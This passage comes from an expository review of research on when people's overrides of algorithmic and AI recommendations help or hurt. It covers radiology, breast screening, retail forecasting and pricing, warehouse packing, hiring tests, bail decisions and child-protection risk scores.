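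The doubts about the updating model do not affect this result, because the calculation uses the radiologists' actual performance, but the result has other limits. The calculation treats each condition separately, whereas a real X-ray may show clearly normal lungs but an uncertain finding in the heart, so a radiologist has to look at it anyway. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew that they received only the difficult ones. The AI dates from 2019, and a better system would probably handle more cases alone, but the experiment cannot show whether radiologists would use its predictions any better.

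### Who gains from assistance

Average effects may hide large benefits for some radiologists. In the main analysis, 48% of radiologists did better with AI than without it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for traits that predict who gains, using 140 radiologists from designs 1 and 2 and all 15 conditions for which the AI made predictions. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict gains, and neither did skill, measured by the radiologist's error without AI.

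Earlier studies had suggested that weaker readers benefit most from AI, but Yu and colleagues show how this result can arise by chance. They found a strong relationship between skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

The quality of the prediction mattered much more than these traits. On a scale from 0 to 100, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the AI was within 20 points of the panel's average probability. It rose by 17 points when the AI was off by more than 80, though such cases were rare. Predictions that were too high did more harm than those that were too low by the same amount. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a wrong prediction, since X-rays that the AI misjudges may be unusual in other ways. An experiment described below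 tests this effect more directly by using AI ratings of mammograms with planted errors.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from all 227 radiologists and reached a partly different conclusion by also measuring self-knowledge, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and accuracy. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time and 92% sure on average has a gap of two points. AI helped radiologists more if they had a smaller gap than others who were equally accurate, or were less accurate than others with the same gap. Accuracy one standard deviation lower was associated with 0.69 percentage points more improvement, and a gap one standard deviation smaller with 0.49 points more.

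These differences are large compared with the average effect of AI, which raised accuracy by only half a percentage point, from 90.1% to 90.6%. By Martin's figures, a radiologist who is one standard deviation less accurate than average but has a correspondingly small gap would gain roughly 1.7 points. Such radiologists are uncommon, since by the same figures accurate radiologists tend to have smaller gaps.

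The result is plausible, because people who know how often they err have a better idea of when to defer, but it is fragile. It is not statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' group, and the finding about confidence is also not significant under another common measure of calibration. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because most of the 15 conditions are rare. A reader who marked every condition as absent would have scored about 95%, and a higher score may mostly reflect fewer false alarms.

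### AI in live screening

The results for AI assistance look much better in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers.

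| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.031). The last row shows cancers that screening missed or that appeared later, and for these the trial establishes only that AI was not appreciably worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the AI group also had more cancers detected (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000 women) and required 44% less reading work.

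This does not contradict the chest X-ray experiment, because the trial changed more than the information radiologists saw. It also directed their attention to the riskiest mammograms, which is a way of dividing the cases. The trial had no group in which the AI only sorted mammograms, so it cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the other help. Studies that tested assistance by itself have had less encouraging results. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement in radiologists who received AI help.

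The women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one, which gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%, so the improvement was in cancers that radiologists already find. A much larger trial, launched in England in November 2026, should show whether the Swedish results hold elsewhere. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

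German screening centres have used AI software that shows radiologists only its confident predictions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists between 2021 and 2023. The software labelled mammograms "normal" if it rated them highly unsuspicious. If it rated one highly suspicious, it showed an alert and marked the suspicious area only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear. It showed no prediction for the rest. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

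The radiologists chose whether to use the AI on each mammogram, and tended to use it on the easier ones. The researchers adjusted for this, but the comparison between readings with and without AI is still weaker than a randomised one. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts where the AI disagreed with them, and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to further tests for 541 women and to 204 cancer diagnoses. It is hard to know how many of the other 1,156 alerts were right because of selective labels.

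Disagreements in the other direction, where doctors called back women whose mammograms the AI had labelled normal, were much less productive. Of the 1,905 women called back this way, 20 had cancer, although some of the readers involved had not seen the label. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the mammograms labelled normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. As in the chest X-ray experiment, using the AI alone worked best when its prediction was highly confident.

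Doctors who make the final decision can also overrule the AI when it is right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replayed the screening of 45,602 British women with AI in place of the second reader. Pairs of specialists then settled the cases that needed arbitration. In the AI version, they reversed roughly 3,900 false alarms but also cleared about 117 women who had cancer or developed it within the next 39 months.

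In 93 of those cases the AI had recommended calling the woman back, though not always for the right reason. Of the 84 cases in which experts had marked where the cancer was, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 and only the cancer in 24. Before arbitration, the AI version caught 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. After arbitration, it caught 9%, not much more than the 6% caught by two human readers with arbitration.

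Radiologists may also become more willing to accept an AI's findings over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to show whether radiologists had learned that the AI was reliable or had begun to check it less.

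In other overrides, the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported. In 54% of these patients' follow-up scans within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment can dissolve a clot within weeks, so a clear later scan does not prove that the radiologist should have accepted the AI's answer.

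## Do overrides help or hurt in business operations?

A company often learns the result of a decision sooner than a hospital does, because sales, packing times and resignations appear in its records within weeks or months. But the records don't show what would have happened if an employee had followed the machine's advice. Employees also choose which advice to reject, so the cases where they override it differ from the cases where they accept it.

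Comparing the cases people override with those they leave alone can make overrides look worse or better than they are, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose a planner changes the software's sales forecasts only for products on promotion. The changed forecasts miss actual sales by 30% on average, and the unchanged ones miss by 20%. The overrides may still have helped, because promotions are hard to predict and the software alone might have missed by 40% on those products. In contrast, a shop manager who overrules the software only for best-sellers will see strong sales of those products even if every override was a mistake.

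Researchers therefore need to estimate what the rejected advice would have achieved. The most reliable way is for the company to ignore some overrides at random.

### New products and old ones

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products at an American chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software flagged products that sold too little to justify their shelf space, and its buyers vetoed more than half of the proposed removals. For each flagged product, the chain followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the buyer's decision in the rest. When a buyer vetoed a removal, the product was therefore dropped from some stores and kept in others.

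The buyers' vetoes reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. For growth-stage parts, which are new to the market, the vetoes raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline. The average loss is only borderline significant in several of the researchers' robustness checks, but the gain on new parts is clear in all of them.

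The software used sales histories, local car registries and the weather, but a new part has no sales history. Owners of cars under warranty usually get replacement parts through a dealership, so an independent chain sees little of the early demand. The manufacturers that supply the dealerships do see it, and buyers told the researchers that they talk to these suppliers all the time.

A veto can only keep a product on the shelf, which tends to be right when sales are about to rise and wrong when they are falling. A simple rule against removing new parts might have done as well as the buyers, so the trial doesn't prove that they knew which new parts would sell.

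The later car-parts experiment gives better evidence that staff have real knowledge. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) covered 17,476 products and 24 of the chain's merchants. The merchants could change the sales forecasts used as inputs to an algorithm for some products, while the algorithm handled the others alone. Their adjustments raised profits by 4.92% on average.

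Let e be the error in the algorithm's forecast and a the merchant's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is e + a, and its variance is

var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2·cov(e, a)

An adjustment unrelated to the algorithm's error only adds noise. Adjustments reduce the variance only if they tend to offset the error strongly enough that cov(e, a) is below −½·var(a). Kesavan and colleagues report a var(a) of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065, so the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130. The average adjustment was close to zero, so merchants were not simply raising or lowering every forecast. Their adjustments were also about the right size. Shrinking each one by 13% would have been ideal on these figures, but it would have made the reduction in variance only 2% larger.

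These totals give most weight to products that sell in large numbers. The next table shows the average squared forecast error by product group, scaled by the number of stores.

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-stage | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High-margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low-margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| From large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 |
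| From small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 |

Only the improvements for growth-stage and high-margin products are statistically significant. Growth-stage products made up 3% of the total. "High-margin" here means a high total gross margin in the previous year, so these products earn the chain most of its money.

Nearly all of the net gain in profit (97%) came from the 20% of products with the highest margins. In some of the lower-margin groups, adjustments reduced profit. If the chain had allowed adjustments only for the 30% of products with the highest margins, it would have gained about 7% more profit from adjustments, and merchants would have had far fewer forecasts to review. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from choosing the best groups after seeing the results. Among established products, the merchants themselves adjusted high-margin products only slightly more often than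 low-margin ones (82% versus 79%).

Merchants' adjustments barely improved the forecasts for products from large suppliers, yet they raised profits more on those products than on products from small suppliers. The effect of a forecast error on profit depends on the product and on whether the forecast is too high or too low, so a company that judges its merchants by forecast accuracy alone may reward the wrong adjustments.

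The two experiments found opposite effects on average, but they don't show that people should adjust an algorithm's inputs and never overrule its output. The first experiment covered only products that the software had marked for removal, so the buyers could help only where that decision was wrong. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of override on the same products.

### Correcting a sales forecast

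Forecasting departments often keep records of both the software's forecast and the planner's, which can be compared with later sales to see which was closer. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 such forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, whereas downward ones typically helped, especially when large.

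An earlier study by Fildes and others, from 2009, was more favourable, finding that adjustments improved forecasts in three of four companies. The two results are compatible because a few large, well-founded corrections can improve a company's average accuracy even if nearly half of its products end up with worse forecasts. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, cite the 2009 study as a case where only large deviations from the software's forecasts helped.

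One explanation for the difference between upward and downward adjustments is that people usually need a concrete reason, such as a lost customer, to make a large cut, but can make a small increase out of optimism alone. Pressure from colleagues may also contribute. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, reports that overrides improved forecasts when sales history was limited or uncertainty was high, but could do harm when managers responded to pressure from stakeholders or had poorly designed incentives.

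Recorded sales are an imperfect check, however. A shop that expects to sell 50 units and orders 50 cannot record sales of 70, even if 70 customers wanted one. Cutting a forecast can therefore reduce the sales it is checked against. Where the records show sales instead of demand, this would make downward adjustments look more accurate than they are, although it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

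Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting sales. A statistical correction for their usual biases improved the adjusted forecasts, so the adjustments contained some useful information along with predictable mistakes. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four detailed case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast better if they limited adjustments.

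### Clearing the stock or earning the most

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, rejected a large share of their pricing software's recommendations during the winter sales of 2010. Every week during the end-of-season sales, the software forecasts demand and recommends the price cuts that would bring in the most revenue. Zara had good reason to expect managers to follow the recommendations, because the software had raised sales revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 trial in two countries and managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated.

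| | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The software often recommended keeping a price unchanged, and managers often cut it anyway. The median recommended reduction was zero, while the median reduction managers chose was about 20%.

Before Zara introduced the software, managers cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they usually aimed to sell at least 90% of it. This rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and can sell 60 at €40 or 90 at €25. The lower price meets the 90% target but brings in €2,250 instead of €2,400. Managers seem to have kept the old rule in mind. Each extra week that the stock was expected to last made them about one percentage point more likely to override the software.

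Managers had also merged groups of products with different prices so that they had fewer prices to set. Each additional price group made an override 2.6 points more likely in countries with Zara's own stores and 1.5 points less likely in franchise countries, though the evidence for the franchise result is weaker. In the joke experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a heavier workload also made people rely more on the algorithm. Busy people can save effort either by following the software or by using a familiar rule, so workload alone doesn't determine which they choose. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers of Zara's own stores, who all worked at headquarters, may have felt that they had to prove themselves in front of their peers.

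The study does not directly estimate what each rejected price would have earned. It relies instead on the 2008 trial, which compared the software with the old way of setting prices. Some overrides may have been right, but they resembled the old rule so closely that it is unlikely most of them drew on special knowledge of a market.

In summer 2011, Zara then began showing managers on screen the revenue earned so far as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no clear effect. A year later it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 points relative to countries with Zara's own stores. Managers had apparently found the revenue figure hard to interpret without a comparison, while stock levels were easy to understand.

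Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the researchers used the managers of its own stores as a comparison group, an imperfect one because those managers had helped to design the new screens. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so some of this convergence would probably have happened anyway. Revenue improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose, but the researchers cannot separate the effect of the software from other changes over those three years.

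Managers elsewhere also depart from advice in systematic ways. In the field experiment in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers constantly postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that after a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, they did not do so for two months, then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs.

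### Advice that makes more work

Some employees reject advice because following it makes more work for them. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested an algorithm that chose which drinks to stock in vending machines around Tokyo. Each week it recommended a selection for every machine and updated its estimates from the sales. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers on average did not follow it. They had a financial incentive to increase sales, but said the advice gave them more work, according to a summary by Kawaguchi's university, HKUST (2022).

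The most successful workers were the most likely to ignore the advice. Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict how well new products would sell, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. Some workers then followed the advice, and the most successful workers were now more likely to do so than the others. The effect was small overall, and the experiment doesn't show whether the predictions improved the advice or only made workers more willing to accept it.

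Workers who used the algorithm avoided the busiest machines and concentrated on those with unpredictable sales. This may have been sensible, because the algorithm learns by trying out products, and a failed trial loses the most money at the busiest machines. But a successful trial also earns the most there, so the workers may have kept the algorithm away from the machines where it could have helped most. The experiment cannot settle this, because only the simulations estimate what the rejected advice would have earned. Kawaguchi's 2019 version also reports that workers followed the advice more when sales were volatile, while a later summary by HKUST (2023) reports that they followed it less.

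Packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had a similar reason to depart from instructions. Software assigned items to boxes and set the packing order so as to leave as little empty space as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. In roughly three quarters of these cases they chose a larger box, according to Christina Imdahl's slides on the study.

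Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers depart from the software's instructions. Sometimes a packer has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. In other cases the instructions are too complicated to carry out exactly, or the packer would rather not try. Packing real objects as tightly as the software proposes may take several attempts, and a packer who gives up halfway has to start again with another box.

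The researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then assigned orders at random to the old or the new software. Among the packages the model picked out, packers moved 23.8% to a larger box under the new software, compared with 29.5% under the old, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the new software could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

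Imdahl's slides report that switched packages took about 50% longer to pack, but this figure compares packages that packers chose to switch with packages they did not, and awkward packages would take longer in any case. The experiment avoids this problem through random assignment, but it doesn't isolate how much time a switch adds. If the 4.5% saving in packing time came entirely from the 5.7-percentage-point drop in switches, each avoided switch would have saved about 79% of an average packing time. That seems too much, so the new instructions probably also saved time on packages that packers would have squeezed into the smaller box.

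The experiment tested a change to the algorithm, not a ban on overrides, so it doesn't show the effect of forcing packers to follow the old instructions. Amazon, by contrast, plans to enforce the use of its warehouse software more strictly. Managers have been overriding, disabling or dodging the software, which moves workers between tasks every few minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report. Without a trial like Alibaba's, Amazon can't easily tell whether its managers are resisting a good system or working around its faults.

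### Exceptions to a hiring test

A company never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, which is known as the problem of selective labels. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, dealt with this by comparing managers instead of applicants. They studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green (the best), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

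The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. The median was only 99 days, part of it in paid training. The test's ratings helped predict length of stay. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* estimates that the test increased completed tenure by about 15% across 131 locations.

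Hoffman and colleagues count it as an exception when a manager hires someone with a yellow rating while an applicant with a green one goes unhired, or someone with a red rating while a yellow or green applicant does. In their data on 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test began, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they had learned something useful in an interview, then among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

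A manager might accept shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires and found no evidence that exceptions raised it. The more serious weakness is that they had no data on job offers. If applicants rated green turn down an unpleasant workplace, its manager has to hire people rated yellow, who may also leave quickly for the same reason. The manager would then appear to have made bad exceptions without having made any. The researchers adjusted for differences between applicant pools and ran further checks to limit this problem, but they could not rule it out the way an experiment could.

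The finding also comes from comparing managers who make many exceptions with those who make few. It implies that the typical firm would gain if the managers who make the most exceptions followed the test more often, but not that a firm should forbid all exceptions, since a manager who makes only a few may choose them well.

### Which overrides pay

The most successful overrides were for valuable products with little sales history, and came from people with information from outside the company's data. Merchants who could ask a large supplier about a new part had all of these advantages. General skill is a less reliable sign that an override will help. The best vending-machine workers were the quickest to ignore the algorithm, but nobody has shown that they were right to do so.

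An override that a company could have predicted from data it already had probably contains little private information about that case. Zara's managers cut prices when stock was high, and Alibaba's packers switched boxes when a package was awkward. Such an override may be a habit, as at Zara, or it may reveal a difficulty that the software ignores, as at Alibaba. The company should try to change a habit, but if the software ignores a difficulty, it should change the software. A merchant's correction after a phone call to a supplier is different, because nothing in the data would have predicted it.

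Whether an override counts as a mistake also depends on what the company measures. Alibaba's software was designed to fill boxes, but its packers also had to close them. Every move to a larger box was a loss by the software's standard, yet the experiment showed that allowing for such moves saved time. Zara's case is less ambiguous because managers' pay depended on the same revenue that the software was designed to maximise.

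Public inspectors have even more goals to balance. Kim, Glaeser, Hillis, Kominers and Luca studied a pilot in an inspections department where two algorithms, one simple and one more sophisticated, predicted violations better than the inspectors. The better predictions did not lead to better decisions, because inspectors often overrode them, partly to pursue other aims of the department. An inspector might prefer to visit several restaurants on one street instead of crossing the city for the one with the highest score. A department that counts only violations will record this as a bad override. If it also cares about travel time, it has to decide how much an hour of an inspector's time is worth before it can tell whether the inspector or the algorithm chose better.

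## What happens when judges and child-protection workers can overrule a risk score?

Judges and child-protection workers, like public inspectors, have duties that a single prediction does not cover. This makes it harder than in business to tell whether their overrides are mistakes, and researchers disagree partly because they have measured different things.

### How the scores work

Developers build a bail score by looking at defendants whom judges released in the past. They find which facts were associated with missed court dates or new arrests, and assign points to each. The judge sees the total, usually grouped into a few levels. Child-protection agencies use similar scores when someone reports a concern about a child and staff must decide whether to send an investigator. The table describes three scores that researchers have studied closely.

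| | Bail, a large mid-Atlantic city | Bail, Dane County, Wisconsin | Child protection, a Colorado county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Missed court dates, new arrests | Missed court dates, new crime, new violent crime | Removal to foster care within two years |
| Main inputs | Age, criminal record, current charges, probation or parole | Age, criminal history | The family's past contact with child protection |
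| What people see | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation | Two scores from 1 to 6, a warning flag for violence and a recommendation | A score from 1 to 20 for each child, without a recommendation |

Judges and child-protection workers can see much that the scores leave out. The Colorado score does not use the allegation that prompted the call. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge's report also includes details such as whether the defendant is homeless and whether court staff think the defendant is a threat to a victim.

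Selective labels are a problem in all of these settings because researchers see only what happened after the decision that was made. In the bail studies, they cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. In Colorado, researchers had hospital records for children whether or not anyone investigated, but a child who stayed healthy after an investigation may never have been in danger, or the investigation may have prevented an injury.

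### Bail judges against the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient or strict than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 10 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. A judge who was merely stricter than the official cut-off would have released those same 80 people.

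The judge detained some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, so no one can observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which gives judges on the same shifts a similar mix of defendants. If a judge released everyone, the results would show the misconduct rate of the whole group. Hardly any judges do that, but some release more than 95% of defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a 100% release rate. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated the procedure for defendants below each score cut-off to estimate what the misconduct rate would be at each release rate if the algorithm chose whom to release.

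About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of six percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is less certain. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in their published article (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025).

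The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved, or 13.2 of every 100 defendants. If 14.7 of every 100 would have misbehaved had everyone been released, the 17 detained would have added only 1.5, a misconduct rate of about 9%. By this estimate, the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released. The margin of error is wide, because an error of one point in the 14.7% changes the rate for detained defendants by about six points. The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable than the comparison with chance.

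### What the better judges do differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did better in the first half of their cases also tended to do better in the second half, so the differences are not just luck. The better judges did not override the algorithm less often, and they used the facts in the score in much the same way as the others. Experience, sex and political affiliation did not predict performance, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

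The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used private information. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographics such as race.

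The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. The shocking case gave almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested.

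These comparisons are less certain than the overall result. Individual estimates were too noisy to identify the best 10% of judges, so the researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of these judges probably did do worse. The better judges also ordered supervision, drug treatment or no contact with a victim more often, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some judges may have succeeded by changing what defendants did instead of predicting it better.

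### Showing one judge the score at random

In Dane County, researchers randomised whether a judge saw the score and its recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe this as the first field experiment of its kind. The judge could require the arrestee to deposit cash bail to go free, or accept a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

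Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

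Judges agreed with the score in 75.5% of cases when they saw it, compared with 69.9% when they didn't. About 25% of arrestees had to post cash bail either way, so the score slightly changed which arrestees had to post it.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers needed to account for two kinds of error. A signature bond is an error if the arrestee then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail is an error if the arrestee would have done neither on a signature bond. The researchers could observe only the first kind directly, but random assignment let them work out how much the second kind differed between the groups.

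Suppose there are 1,000 arrestees in each group. Without the score, the judge grants 750 signature bonds, and 600 of those people behave well. With the score, the judge grants 740, and 605 behave well. The number of visible errors, meaning people who misbehave after getting a signature bond, falls from 150 to 135. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both. Since the judge gave signature bonds to five more of these people with the score, about five fewer had to post cash bail unnecessarily. Total errors therefore fall by about 20.

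Seeing the score did not significantly change either kind of error or their total. The researchers then looked for types of case where showing the score would help. The best rule they found would show it only for arrestees with high scores and a violence flag, and would cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate a range for its performance, using a method published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. When the judge granted a signature bond and the score would have required cash bail, the outcome shows which was right. When the judge required cash bail and the score would not have, they consider the best and worst possible outcomes. Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Llama 3,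 a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge given the same facts.

This result need not conflict with the finding that most bail judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed and compare how well judges and the algorithm choose whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the recommendations as they stand, and in Dane County these called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. If 5 arrestees in 100 would commit a violent crime, requiring cash bail from 36 must be unnecessary for at least 31 of them, however well the score ranks people. A better cut-off might remove much of the score's disadvantage.

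The trial also provides little evidence about other judges, because it included only one, as Grimon and Mills point out in their child-protection study. That judge saw the score in about half of the cases and may have applied lessons from those cases to the rest, which would hide part of the score's effect.

### Recommendations and blame

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an account of this research in Kentucky, that decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges expect from a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone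 against advice may expect more blame if things go wrong.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little, so the increase was not a sign that judges had learned to use the algorithm better.

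In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to a risk score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The study did not detect the hoped-for gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

An early version of the study, which Doleac (2019) presented at Harvard, isolated the effect of the "low-risk" label by comparing offenders just above and just below the cut-off. These offenders are almost alike, so a jump in imprisonment at that point probably comes from the label. Scoring just above the cut-off raised the chance of imprisonment by 6–7 percentage points. This shows that judges paid attention to the label, but it does not show whether the extra prison sentences were justified.

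*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research on criminal courts and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### When the score itself was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault created an unplanned test of whether child-protection workers notice wrong risk scores. The system had miscalculated some facts about families' past contact with child protection, so some of the scores on screen were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline workers who saw these scores when deciding which reports needed investigation.

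The test compares families who had the same displayed score but different correct scores. If workers followed only the displayed score, they would investigate these families equally often. If they investigated families with higher correct scores more often, they must have used other information. Because the comparison uses the workers' decisions and not what later happened to the children, it largely avoids the problem of selective labels.

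The workers did compensate for the errors. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they could look up the correct information in the county's records, which helped them make better-informed decisions. An agency that wants people to catch such errors therefore has to give them the underlying records and let them depart from the score.

Workers were well placed to catch this kind of fault, because someone who reads a family's file can see that the history is worse than the score implies. They could not tell from the file that a formula gives a certain fact too much weight. Moving towards the corrected score also does not prove that a decision was better, because that score is itself only a prediction.

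### A randomised trial in child protection

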